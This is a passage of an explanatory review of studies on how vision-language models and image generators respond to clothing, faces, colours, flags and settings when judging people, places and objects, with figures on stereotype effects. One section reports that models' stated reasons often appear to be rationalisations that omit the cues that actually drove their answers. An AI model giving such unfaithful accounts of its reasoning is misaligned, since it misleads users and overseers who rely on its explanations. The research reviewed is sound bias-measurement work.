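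The choice of word pair mattered even more than the choice of feature. Across all the edits, the score for "stylish" rose by an average of 0.244 and the score for "wealthy" by 0.114, while the scores for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" hardly changed. Even when direction is ignored, so that increases and decreases cannot cancel out, the shifts were at least twice as large for social status and appearance as for qualities such as honesty and friendliness.

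Models that infer wealth from clothes may be right on average, but they can misjudge a rich person in torn jeans. The honesty results count against a strong version of the argument, in which any sign of low status also makes a person seem morally worse.

### Age, body type and the missing headscarf

Kolli and colleagues also compared the unedited faces with one another. For each word pair, they calculated each group's average score and then the standard deviation across groups. Averaged over all word pairs and models, the standard deviation was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. For two groups, a standard deviation of 0.030 corresponds to a gap of 0.06, or six percentage points. Elderly and obese faces generally received less favourable descriptions.

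The argument about cultural signs is incomplete, because the largest differences between groups concern age and body type, which people don't wear like a headscarf or a uniform. If a developer removed every shortcut based on clothing, the model would still rate elderly and obese people less favourably.

The small differences between ethnic groups are harder to interpret. The faces had no headwear, jewellery or background, so most signs of ethnicity and religion were missing. The differences could be small because models judge ethnic groups mainly by such signs, or because ethnicity has little influence on these models. Testing faces that differ in cultural dress could help decide between the two explanations.

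Kolli and colleagues generated faces with headscarves, but the headscarf was not among the 34 features that the models judged. The results include only two kinds of headwear, a cap and a beanie, and both had almost no effect. A headscarf has religious associations that a beanie lacks, so the beanie result is weak evidence about headscarves.

All of the study's faces are artificial, so "Middle Eastern" means whatever the image generator draws when a prompt asks for Middle Eastern features. The models also had to choose one of two words and were told that there was no correct answer. A model that calls someone fraudulent under those conditions might never do so without being made to choose. The size of the shifts also varied between models. Clothes had half as much effect on Gemma 4 as on the older Gemma 3, although the same kinds of features mattered most in both.

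Any list of features also depends on what the researchers thought to include. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that proposes features and edits pictures to test them, which could help find features that people overlook.

### How a cue can matter without changing the answer

About two-thirds of the shifts that Kolli and colleagues measured were close to zero. Some of the edits behind those shifts may still have affected the model, because the researchers counted answers, and a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it.

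The size of this problem depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks words. Suppose a model gives "honest" a probability of p and "fraudulent" a probability of 1 − p. At temperature T, it answers "honest" with probability

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

Kolli and colleagues set T to 0.2, so the exponent is 5. If a headscarf lowers p from 99% to 80%, the model will still answer "honest" 99.9% of the time, and a researcher who counts answers will see no shift. But if p falls from 55% to 45%, the share of "honest" answers drops from 73% to 27%. Counting answers therefore hides changes when p is near 0% or 100% and magnifies them when p is near 50%. This may partly explain why honesty hardly moved.

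Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, looked for hidden effects inside the models. They generated over 800 pictures of people whose gender wasn't visible, such as figures without a visible face, in 15 occupations. When they asked four open models to describe what each person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, usually avoided it too, but it described 80% of the delivery drivers as male.

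The models stopped giving neutral answers when the researchers asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" All four models answered "male" for every firefighter. They also answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers and 72% to 97% of the babysitters, although more than nine in ten US workers in each occupation are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which every model mostly answered "female".

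### Measuring an association inside a model

These answers could mean that the models found nothing in a hair salon to suggest a woman. To check, Marin-Llobet and colleagues built a score from the models' internal representations. A generative vision-language model divides a picture into small patches and represents each as a vector, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. The score for a patch at a given layer takes three steps:

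1. An existing method called LatentLens translates the patch's vector into the space that the model uses for text.
2. The program finds the 20 nearest words in a list of 21 female terms, such as "mother" and "she", and 21 male terms, such as "father" and "he".
3. Each female term counts as +1 and each male term as −1, and the score is the average.

For example, a patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours would score (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

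The researchers checked the method on pictures without people, which scored almost exactly zero on average. When they added a man or a woman to a picture of a kitchen, the score moved in the expected direction and the strongest patches were on the person. Randomly swapping the male and female labels in the word list removed 98% of the signal.

For the pictures of unclear gender, the score often disagreed with the answer. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers had female scores in the middle layers, but the models' combined answers were mostly "male". The researchers found no occupation with a male score and mostly "female" answers. The score and the answer agreed for firefighters, who had male scores and "male" answers, and for makeup artists, who had female scores and mostly "female" answers.

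An internal association could still be a by-product that has no influence on the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL by subtracting the average vector of the male words from that of the female words and scaling the result to length 1. This gave them a direction d, which they removed from each patch's vector h at a middle layer:

h ← h − (h · d) d

The dot product h · d measures how far h points along d, so removing that amount leaves the vector with no component in that direction. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at zero for firefighters. In a separate test on occupations with mostly "male" answers, adding a female direction raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random direction of the same length made almost no difference.

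These tests used only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation, but the changes were large. They suggest that the female association influenced the answers, though usually not enough to outweigh whatever favoured "male". So a model may well have used the cues that point to a woman even when it answers "male" for a hairdresser.

### What a pink hat changes

The colour of a single garment can affect the same score. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of a construction worker's hat or a nurse's scrubs. A pink hat roughly halved the construction workers' male score, and pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female score compared with blue ones. This is probably because pink tends to appear with women and girls in the training data.

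The construction workers' score was still male when they wore the pink hat. If the model kept answering "male" for all of them, a study that counted answers would find no effect from the hat. The colour test covers only one model's internal score, so it doesn't show how often pink changes an answer. But it does show why an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignored a garment. The same hat might change the answer for someone in a less typically male job.

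A neutral answer is also weak evidence that a model doesn't associate an activity with gender, because developers train models to avoid mentioning gender when a picture doesn't make it clear. "The person is arranging flowers" is a good answer whatever the model's internal score. The association can still matter if someone uses the model's vectors directly, for example to search or rank pictures. In a small trial, 70% to 80% of the reference pictures closest to the florists and preschool teachers of unclear gender showed women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, partly because the women in their reference pictures were in indoor service settings and the men were outdoors.

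The researchers' explanation for the "male" answers is less certain than the association itself. In the layers closest to the output, the female scores fell sharply while the male scores held steady or rose, which they describe as a filter that suppresses the female signal. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning showed the same pattern more weakly, so instruction tuning probably didn't create it. But the model produces its answer from the text positions, which may receive the relevant image information in earlier layers. Changes to the image patches near the output might then have little effect on the answer. Adding the female direction in the late layers didn't change the answers, which fits this explanation, though the researchers caution that the addition was proportionally smaller there.

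The score also depends on LatentLens, and the paper doesn't test how much the results would change with a different method. A separately trained classifier agreed only moderately with the score (correlation 0.52).

### Refusing to answer and using the cue anyway

Sexual orientation is a clearer case of a model withholding a judgment but still responding to appearance. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two commercial image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, to edit 1,002 artificial faces to make each person look "gay" or "straight". Each request also included one of four racial or ethnic labels and an instruction not to add flags, symbols or other people. Google's model almost always complied. OpenAI's still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five attempts, depending on the source of the faces.

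Yet both models always refused to answer when the researchers showed them a face and asked whether the person was gay or straight. They also refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

The researchers then asked the models, without mentioning the edit, for a short sketch of each edited person as a character in a novel. Sketches of the "gay" versions mentioned fashion and theatre more often, and those of the "straight" versions mentioned sports such as football. The people pictured aren't real, so the sketches can't be accurate inferences about anyone's orientation. The models responded to stereotyped features that an image model had added.

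This experiment can't identify the feature responsible, because each edit could change the hair, skin, expression and clothes together. Separate classifiers could tell the "gay" and "straight" versions apart 83% to 88% of the time, and an analysis of the pixels suggested that they relied mainly on skin and hair. Hair mattered more for faces that looked female, which Datta and colleagues connect with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. But the model that wrote the sketches may have relied on different features from the classifiers.

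### Colour in descriptions of people

The pink hat affected an internal score. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) examined whether colour also changes what models write. Choi, Kim and colleagues generated white, red and blue versions of the same scenes, 18,360 pictures in all, and asked eight open models to "Describe this person objectively." A program then scored each description for warmth and competence by comparing it with words such as "friendly" and "capable".

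For all eight models, descriptions of the blue pictures scored lower on competence than descriptions of the red ones, and for seven models they also scored lower than descriptions of the white ones. Descriptions of the red pictures scored lowest on warmth for all eight models. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models have learned human associations, such as red with competition and white with the uniforms of skilled professionals.

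The effects are probably small. The paper reports t-statistics, which grow with the number of pictures as well as the size of the effect. For a paired comparison, dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs gives the average difference in standard deviations. With 6,120 pairs, the difference in judged competence between blue and red clothes ranges from 0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the model. The edits also changed the colour tone of the whole picture, so the results can't be attributed to clothes alone.

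The competence score may also be unreliable. Descriptions of men scored lower on it than descriptions of women for almost every model, even though the words most closely associated with men included "intellectual" and "responsibility", and those for women included "graceful" and "beauty".

### What models give as their reasons

It would be much easier to ask a model which cue it used. Desai and colleagues showed five open models 420 cropped faces, 30 for each combination of seven racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The models' stated reasons for both "Criminal" and "Homemaker" included turbans. The models also referred to hijabs, but they rarely mentioned anything comparable for other groups, giving explanations such as "professional demeanor" or "smiling" instead. This resembles captions, whose writers mention what departs from the assumed norm.

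Still, Desai and colleagues suspect that the explanations are often rationalisations for choices that depended on unmentioned cues. When explanations were required, "Criminal" predictions fell from 8 to 5, but with so few predictions, the drop could easily be due to chance. The predictions remained skewed towards the same groups.

In an example from Marin-Llobet and colleagues, Qwen2-VL's output for a figure carrying flowers was "male". Its explanation included the flowers, the typical association of flower shops with women, and the fact that the job isn't gender-specific, but no reason for "male". Removing a turban from an image and repeating the question is therefore a better way to test whether the turban made a model choose "Criminal" than reading the model's explanation, preferably with the probabilities recorded as well as the answer.

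### Closed models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters. *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Oses, Muñoz-Garcia and Consuegra-Ayala) instead tested the commercial chatbots ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot and Grok on fashion images, using prompts that gave no hint of gender. ChatGPT and Grok often assigned a gender and reinforced stereotypes, while Copilot more often wrote neutral captions. Grok made the fewest errors but assigned a gender even when the cues were ambiguous. This comparison doesn't show which garment or feature led to a gender label.

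Kolli and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zhao and Yamasaki that changed single visual attributes in tests of closed models. None of the experiments described here covers the leading closed models of late 2026, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in the systems people now use most.

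## Do models infer the place from the person, and the person from the place?

People's appearance and surroundings are correlated in web images, so a model could use either as a proxy for the other. It could use the people standing in a street to guess where the street is, or use the mosque behind a woman in a headscarf to answer questions about her. Both shortcuts tend to fail for tourists, migrants and their descendants.

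### The same street with a different person

Niccoli and colleagues tested whether models infer the place from the person. They took 329 photographs with known coordinates, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, none with a person in the foreground. An image-editing model then made 28 versions of each photograph by adding a person, covering seven perceived races, two genders, and prompts with or without clothing associated with the race. Together with the originals, this made 9,541 images. The coordinates stay fixed, so any change in the predicted location comes from the edit.

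A prediction counts as correct at the continent level if it falls within 2,500 km of the true location. GeoCLIP, a specialist system that matches images with coordinates, got 81.9% of the original scenes right and 55.3% of the edited ones, a relative fall of about a third. The relative fall was between 16% and 25% for the four general-purpose generative models tested and larger for the three specialist systems, reaching 47%. These averages appear to include the one in seven insertions where the person's group matches the region, so the fall for mismatched people is probably larger.

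Lower accuracy doesn't show where the wrong predictions went. For that, the researchers assigned each group r a list of countries, R(r), and defined a measure called POPI-Attack:

POPI-A(r) = (scenes whose prediction moves into R(r) when a person of group r appears) / (scenes whose original prediction lay outside R(r))

If a system places 200 scenes outside East Asia, but places 60 of them in East Asia once an East Asian person appears in them, its score is 30%. GeoCLIP averaged 29.3%. The other two specialist systems scored about the same or higher, and the four generative models between 16% and 24%.

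Adding a person moved 30.7% of GeoCLIP's initially correct predictions out of the right region, and the POPI-Attack score suggests that most of these moves went to the region for that person's group rather than scattering. By a rough calculation, if the direction had nothing to do with the person, at most about a sixth of the moves would end up in that region, and POPI-Attack would be well under 10%, which is lower than the actual score.

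The groups differed a good deal. For GeoCLIP, the results were:

| Group of the added person | Predictions pulled to the group's region | Change in accuracy with requested clothing | Change in accuracy with blurred face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 37.1% | −15.5 points | +8.8 points |
| Southeast Asian | 33.0% | −9.0 | +7.9 |
| Latino | 30.2% | −5.4 | +11.7 |
| Indian | 30.0% | −3.6 | +8.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 29.5% | +0.4 | +10.7 |
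| East Asian | 28.7% | −10.6 | +9.2 |
| White | 16.5% | −1.6 | +1.7 |

White people had the least influence on the predicted location. This may be because the web contains so many pictures of White people in so many places that their presence is weak evidence of where a scene is.

The country lists are crude. The list for Black people covers most of Africa, including Egypt and Morocco, but Jamaica and Haiti are listed under "Latino" and the United States under "White". If a Black person in the image changed the predicted location from Paris to Atlanta or Kingston, POPI-Attack would not count the change.

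### When a person is real evidence

People do tend to resemble others who live nearby, so a system that ignored them completely would throw away information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a street is 80% likely to be in Europe and 5% likely to be in East Asia. East Asian people make up 3% of the people in photographs of Europe and 90% of those in photographs of East Asia. When an East Asian person appears in the street, the odds become

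(0.05 × 0.90) : (0.80 × 0.03) = 0.045 : 0.024

or nearly two to one in favour of East Asia. A perfect reasoner would change its answer. By the standard from the section on training, a system takes a shortcut only if it gives the person more weight than this.

The test scenes don't follow those proportions, because the researchers put every group in every region equally often. This makes the influence of the person easy to see, but it also lowers the score of a system that uses a correlation found in ordinary photographs. So the fall in accuracy alone can't show that the systems give the person too much weight.

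Landmarks are better evidence. If a famous building leaves only a one in 10,000 chance that the scene is in East Asia, the same calculation still favours Europe by more than 300 to one, so the person should not change the prediction. But in scenes with a landmark, adding a person moved 26.0% of GeoCLIP's initially correct predictions out of the right region, compared with 33.2% in scenes without a landmark. Some of the landmarks may be obscure enough to leave doubt, but the difference is still small for a system that is supposed to weigh the evidence.

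Adding a person to a scene can also correct a wrong answer. Niccoli and colleagues report that for some groups, adding a person who matched the region raised continent-level accuracy. Of the scenes that GeoCLIP had placed in the wrong region, 20.9% moved to the correct one after the edit. The figure was 38.3% when the added person was Middle Eastern and 10.1% when the person was White. GeoCLIP may have misplaced many Middle Eastern scenes at first, which would leave more errors that adding a Middle Eastern person could correct. An ordinary accuracy test would count these answers as correct, although GeoCLIP hadn't become any better at recognising places.

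### What else the edit changed

Adding a person hides part of the scene, and the editing model also changes the rest. To separate these effects, the researchers cut the added person out of the edited photograph and blacked out the same shape in the original. GeoCLIP then scored 73.4% on the originals and 72.7% on the edited versions, so the background changes had little effect on its score.

Combining this with the results for blurred faces gives an approximate breakdown of the 26.6 points that GeoCLIP lost. Hiding part of the scene accounts for 8.5 points, changes to the background for 0.7, the face for 8.4, and everything else about the person for 9.0. That last category could include clothing, hair, build and skin outside the face.

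Niccoli and colleagues attribute both the face's share and the remaining 9.0 points to the person's demographic features. Some of the loss may instead occur because any large object in the foreground could draw a system's attention away from the buildings. They didn't insert a postbox or a tree for comparison. This affects the size of the loss more than the direction of the errors, since a postbox wouldn't shift predictions towards Africa or East Asia the way people with different demographic features did.

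The clothing results need more care because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the lists of garments. The list for White people includes things like jeans, suits and trench coats, which people wear all over the world, while the list for Black people includes the dashiki, the agbada and kente cloth, which are West African. A kente dress is fairly good evidence of West Africa, but jeans are almost no evidence of Europe. The difference between a loss of 15.5 points and one of 1.6 may therefore reflect the lists as much as the groups.

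The women's clothing list for Middle Eastern people includes the abaya and a "jilbab with hijab", so these prompts are the closest the experiment comes to testing the effect of headscarves. Requesting such clothing left GeoCLIP's accuracy almost unchanged, but the clothing may still have influenced its guesses. The comparison prompts asked for a Middle Eastern person without mentioning clothes, and the editing model may have drawn headscarves and robes anyway. If it did, both sets of pictures contained the cue. Requesting the clothing also had little effect on accuracy for Middle Eastern people in the other six systems, ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.7.

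### Country and race without a scene

A face can shift a model's prediction towards East Asia only if the model has linked that kind of face with East Asia. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) looked for such links in pictures with no scene. They used the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised photographs of 597 volunteers against a white background. The volunteers, all recruited in the United States, stated their own race or ethnicity.

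BLIP, an early generative model, received each photograph with the question "Is this person an American?" It answered "yes" for 97% of the White volunteers, 68% of the Black ones, 61% of the Latino ones and 3% of the Asian ones. When the question was which state the person lived in, BLIP answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers, but named a US state more than 97% of the time for all the other groups.

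World population figures don't justify these answers. Most people of Asian descent live in Asia, but most White and Black people aren't American either, so a system that followed those figures would answer "no" for every group. The answer "China" to the question about states is even harder to justify, because the question implies that the person lives in a country with states, and for the other groups BLIP answered as if that country were the United States.

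At the level of whole populations, similar associations can be quite accurate. Wolfe and Caliskan had CLIP rank 432 faces, split equally among the four groups, by how well they matched "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state. They then counted how many faces from each group were in the top 108. States with a larger Black population tended to get more Black faces, with a correlation of 0.90. Across all four groups, the counts explained 74% of the variation in the census figures. CLIP had apparently learned much about who lives where from captions alone.

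The ranking also returned Black and Asian faces at higher rates than their shares in the census, which the paper treats as a sign of bias. Part of this excess comes from the study's design, because each group supplied a quarter of the faces. Even a random selection would be 25% Asian, several times the Asian share of the US population.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, extended the question to other countries. Four models chose the best match for each face photograph from captions such as "A person from China". BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, matched 67% of White faces with the United States and 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo. The other models spread their choices more widely.

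The researchers gave each group its own list of eight to ten countries, so no model could match a White face with Nigeria or an East Asian face with the United States. The study therefore can't show how strongly the models link race with place in general. It shows only which of the listed countries a model treats as typical of each group. The list for Black people included the United States and Brazil, which makes BLIP-2's strong preference for Congo more striking.

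The study also added traits to the captions, as in "A talented person from Kenya". Madasu and colleagues write that BLIP-2 linked all the negative traits of Black people with Congo, but their figures don't quite support this. Congo came first for "criminal", "poor", "violent" and "illiterate", but Ethiopia came first for "lazy" and "dangerous", and the strongest match with Congo was for "hardworking", at 91%. Bhutan, one of the smallest countries in the study, came first among South Asian faces for both "honest" and "lazy". BLIP-2 seems to have favoured a few countries largely regardless of the trait, which is still a flaw, but a different one from associating Congolese people with crime in particular.

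### The same person in a different place

Researchers study the opposite inference by keeping the person the same and changing the place. *Cultural counterfactuals*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a collection of 59,827 images built for this purpose. The researchers generated artificial people of varied race, age and gender, then used an editing model to place each one in several real scenes. Each set of images shows one person in different settings. The collection has 5,163 sets with the places of worship of six religions, 2,669 with eight countries, and 2,499 with homes or neighbourhoods at three income levels.

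The researchers kept a picture only if a vision-language model could still recognise the setting after software had removed the person. This ensures that the cue is visible, but it also favours unmistakable mosques and slums over the vaguer backgrounds of everyday photographs, where the effects may be weaker.

They collected more than nine million responses from open models, including suggestions for the person's salary and rent. For each person, they compared the amount suggested in one setting with that person's average across all settings. If a model suggested 40,000 dollars for a woman beside a mosque and 44,000 for the same woman beside a church, her face and clothes couldn't explain the gap. The settings changed the amounts, but the pattern differed from model to model. Toxic responses were concentrated on certain religions and on low-income settings.

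If a model predicts different salaries in India and France, the difference may just reflect local pay. A salary gap between a mosque and a church is also ambiguous, because the model may infer a country from the building and adjust the salary to match, using the building as a proxy for country instead of religion. Holding the country fixed, for example by using churches and mosques in the same city, would help separate the effects of country and religion.

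In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) used the same pictures to study which moral, ethical and political values models attribute to the person shown. They gathered 4.8 million answers, mainly from six open models. A language model sorted the values into the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that divides morality into concerns such as care, loyalty and respect for authority.

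For two of the six models, LLaVA and Molmo, at least 98% of an apparently strong response to the setting was noise, because their answers varied almost as much when the setting stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-VL, nearly all of the variation came from the setting. Qwen3.6 showed some of the clearest patterns. When it listed ethical values, the share of matching words that conveyed warmth fell from 71% in low-income settings to 43% in high-income ones, while the share that conveyed competence rose from 24% to 31%. The share of warm words was 93% for people at a Christian church and 52% for the same people at a Hindu temple.

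Such differences might be stereotypes, or they might reflect real differences between groups. To find out, Howard and colleagues compared them with two large surveys of self-reported values: the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with data from 22 countries, and the World Values Survey, with data from 66. They kept only loyalty, authority and sanctity, the three categories on which the surveys agreed well. Their main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the survey put the settings in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

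| Average rank correlation with surveys | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Country, Moral Foundations Questionnaire | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| Country, World Values Survey | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Religion, World Values Survey | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| Income, World Values Survey | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The models' answers generally track the surveys weakly. Qwen3.6 had the best result, 0.73, but reached only 0.18 against the World Values Survey. No model did best on more than one of the four comparisons.

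All six models made the same error. In the World Values Survey, people with low incomes express more support for authority, such as confidence in the army and the police, than people with high incomes, but the models attributed more respect for authority to people in richer settings. The correlations between the models' ordering of the income levels and the survey's ranged from −0.33 to −0.83. Three income levels have only six possible orders, so a single correlation is coarse. For example, −0.83 is the average correlation across three kinds of question, two with the order exactly reversed and one with it partly reversed. The agreement among the six models is more convincing than any one of these numbers.

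### When the person outweighs the setting

In one case from the same study, a person's appearance seems to override the place. Howard and colleagues counted how often a model matched the survey on which of two income settings should score higher on a value. Guessing would match 50% of the time. Gemma 3 matched the survey 85% of the time for pictures of Black people, but 19% of the time for pictures of Middle Eastern people in the same kinds of setting. For Middle Eastern people, Qwen3.6 matched it 11% of the time, and two other models were also below 40%.

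The researchers suggest that these models attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever the setting. That would be a shortcut, in which the face triggers a fixed description regardless of the house behind it. But this doesn't fully explain the 11% agreement with the survey. If the setting made no difference, the order would be more or less random and agreement would be near 50%. The much lower figure means that the setting did matter, and that the model usually put the settings in the opposite order from the survey.

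A milder version appeared with nationality. When the setting was the United States, Gemma 3's agreement with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire was between 81% and 94% for every group except Middle Eastern people, for whom it was 61%. Two other models showed a similar gap. This resembles BLIP's answers about who is American, though the exception there was a different group. The models seem less likely to describe a Middle Eastern person in an American setting the way they describe others there.

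To see how much the images contributed, the researchers replaced each one with a description such as "a picture of a person in a Christian church". Qwen2.5-VL's correlation with the survey on religion fell from 0.41 to 0.04, so the pictures carried information missing from the descriptions. The error about authority became weaker but didn't disappear. The average correlation across the four models with usable answers was −0.54 with images and −0.18 without. The language models had probably learned part of the association from text, and the pictures strengthened it.

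The surveys are an imperfect standard because they record what people say about themselves, and a person standing in front of a mosque may be a tourist. Even a model that matched the survey averages would have no good basis for describing one stranger's values. Howard and colleagues say that refusing may be the better response, which Gemma 4 did more than 90% of the time.

### Dishes, flags and fires

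Models also use the surroundings to identify objects, a task that usually has a clear right answer. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, collected pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They added another country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both. In some versions they pasted a small picture into a corner, and in others an image generator worked the flag or landmark into the scene. The full set, including the originals, had 5,451 images. Fourteen model configurations, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, had to name the object and its country of origin.

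A pasted flag lowered accuracy by up to 18.4%, and a pasted landmark by up to 6.9%. Generated scenes lowered accuracy by 17.3% on average, about twice the 8.4% average for pasted pictures. Some of the difference may come from the generator altering the object itself. The researchers rated a sample of the generated pictures 4.49 out of 5 for quality, with clothing the least realistic.

The wrong answers often named the country of the added flag or landmark, more often in the models and regions with the lowest accuracy. In one example, Gemini's written reasoning identified a garment as West or Central African, then used the flag to narrow the answer to the Democratic Republic of Congo. Using a flag this way is reasonable in an ordinary photograph, since restaurants and festivals often display the flag of the country whose food or clothes they present. The flag becomes a shortcut when it changes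 the answer for an object the model could have recognised. The fall in accuracy suggests that this happened fairly often, because the models had answered correctly without the flag.

When GPT-5 was wrong but didn't follow the added cue, it named India 9.1% of the time and China 6.7%. Irawan and colleagues suspect that these countries are common in the training data. Surroundings other than flags also affect models' answers. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that adding a cultural background to pictures of food lowered the accuracy of ten models by 14%, and that models gave different answers for the same dish in different settings.

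The problem also affects how models identify events, as the fire pictures from the first section show. A crowd and a blaze at night could be a festival or a disaster, depending on details such as whether the fire is under control. Yu and colleagues describe cases in which models called emergencies Las Fallas, Burning Man or Guy Fawkes Night. However, only ten of their 77 pictures showed emergencies. Judging by their scores, the nine models made about ten errors in 90 answers on these, and eight of those errors came from the four open models.

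Ten pictures are too few to establish an error rate. The worst model, the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, got three wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The models that got none wrong could still fail on a quarter of such pictures. The paper also reports some details inconsistently. In one table the larger Qwen model calls a wildfire Guy Fawkes Night, and in another it answers Burning Man.

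The errors on real festivals are more informative, because there were 67 pictures and they did show cultural events, as the question implied. When the smaller Qwen model couldn't identify a festival, it tended to answer with a familiar name, Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man, both of which are well documented online. GPT-5's preference for India and China followed the same pattern.

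## What do image generators add when a prompt names a group?

A model that labels pictures infers a category from a visual feature, for example "Muslim" from a headscarf. A text-to-image model starts with the category and has to fill in everything the prompt leaves open, such as the person's age, clothes and surroundings. The prompt "an Iranian person" doesn't mention a beard, but the model has to draw the person with or without one.

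The two directions depend on different proportions. In the invented collection of captioned pictures, half of the pictures with a headscarf have "Muslim" in the caption, but three-quarters of the pictures with "Muslim" in the caption show a headscarf. A generator that copied this collection perfectly would therefore draw a headscarf for "a Muslim" three times out of four, although only one in three Muslims in the collection wears one.

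### How a word steers a picture

Many generators learn by repairing damaged pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict how to get back to the original. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network's predictions in many small steps. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, write each step for newer models as

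x_{t+1} = x_t + v(x_t, t, prompt)

where x_t is the unfinished picture at step t and v, the "velocity", is the change that the network predicts.

At the first step the picture is only noise, so the network can use only the prompt to predict the final picture. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the training pictures with similar captions. For the prompt "Iranian person", the first step therefore moves towards a blurred average of those pictures. If most of them show beards, the average has a dark patch around the chin, and later steps tend to sharpen it into a beard.

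This alone wouldn't make the pictures less varied than the training data, because each one starts from different noise. But many generators also use classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes pictures match their prompts more closely. The program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. In an idealised version, the probability of a feature f for a prompt c becomes proportional to

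p(f) × [ p(f|c) / p(f) ]^w

where w is the strength of the guidance, and w = 1 means none. The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is the PMI. In the invented collection, the ratio is 25 for a headscarf and 0.26 for a bare head. With w = 2, the share of pictures for "a Muslim" that show a headscarf would rise from 75% to 99.7%. Real generators follow this formula only roughly, but it shows how a setting that improves the match with the prompt can remove most of the variety.

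Too little variety is a different harm from a wrong label. One picture of an Iranian man with a beard is a good answer to the prompt, but a thousand such pictures, with no women and no clean-shaven men, give a false idea of Iranians. Tests that score each picture by how well it matches its prompt can't detect this problem, and a generator with the problem may even score higher. If "Muslim" matches pictures with a headscarf best, as in the invented collection, a generator would score best by drawing a headscarf every time.

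### Beards, turbans and sombreros

Dehdashtian and colleagues cite *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that seemingly neutral prompts can produce images with lighter skin and Western settings.

Their own toolkit, OASIS, examines prompts that name a group. They generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three models: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a newer model from the company Black Forest Labs. ChatGPT suggested features to look for, and CLIP judged whether each picture showed them. The stereotype score for a feature is

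Ψ = max(0, share in the pictures − share in the real world)

A generator that drew too few male doctors would be biased, but it would score zero for the stereotype that doctors are men.

| Feature | Real-world share used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian: man | 50% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 83.6% |
| Iranian: beard | 34% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 83.5% |
| Iranian: turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
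| Mexican: moustache | 25% (assumed) | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| Mexican: sombrero | 50% (assumed) | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |
| Indian: bindi or tilak | 50% (assumed) | 61.7% | 59.3% | 86.7% |
| Indian: turban | 2% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Turbans on Iranians are the clearest case, because few Iranians wear them and all three models far exceed the real share. Beards are also too common, partly because the images show so few women. If 34% of Iranians have beards and half are men, about 68% of the men have one. A model that drew almost only men, with beards at the normal rate, would therefore give beards to about 67% of the people it drew. This accounts for roughly half of the excess in both versions of Stable Diffusion. The rest comes from giving nearly every man a beard.

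Some of the other scores mean little. Where the researchers found no statistics, they assumed that half of people have the feature, because wearing it is a choice. Stable Diffusion 3 put a sombrero on more than one in six of the Mexicans it depicted, but its stereotype score was still zero. Had they assumed a more realistic figure, such as 1%, the score would have been 16.6 points.

CLIP's classification errors add some uncertainty. It correctly classified hats in 96% of celebrity photographs but beards in only 83%. It may also tend to detect a beard when the rest of the picture suggests one, as it did with the missing frisbee.

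A generator could match the real proportions and still draw the same few people over and over, so OASIS also scores variety. To do this, it finds the main ways the pictures in a set differ, then measures how closely these match the change from, for example, "no beard" to "beard". Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have low variety for all three nationalities, even where its stereotype scores had improved. FLUX.1 varied hats and turbans more than beards and moustaches.

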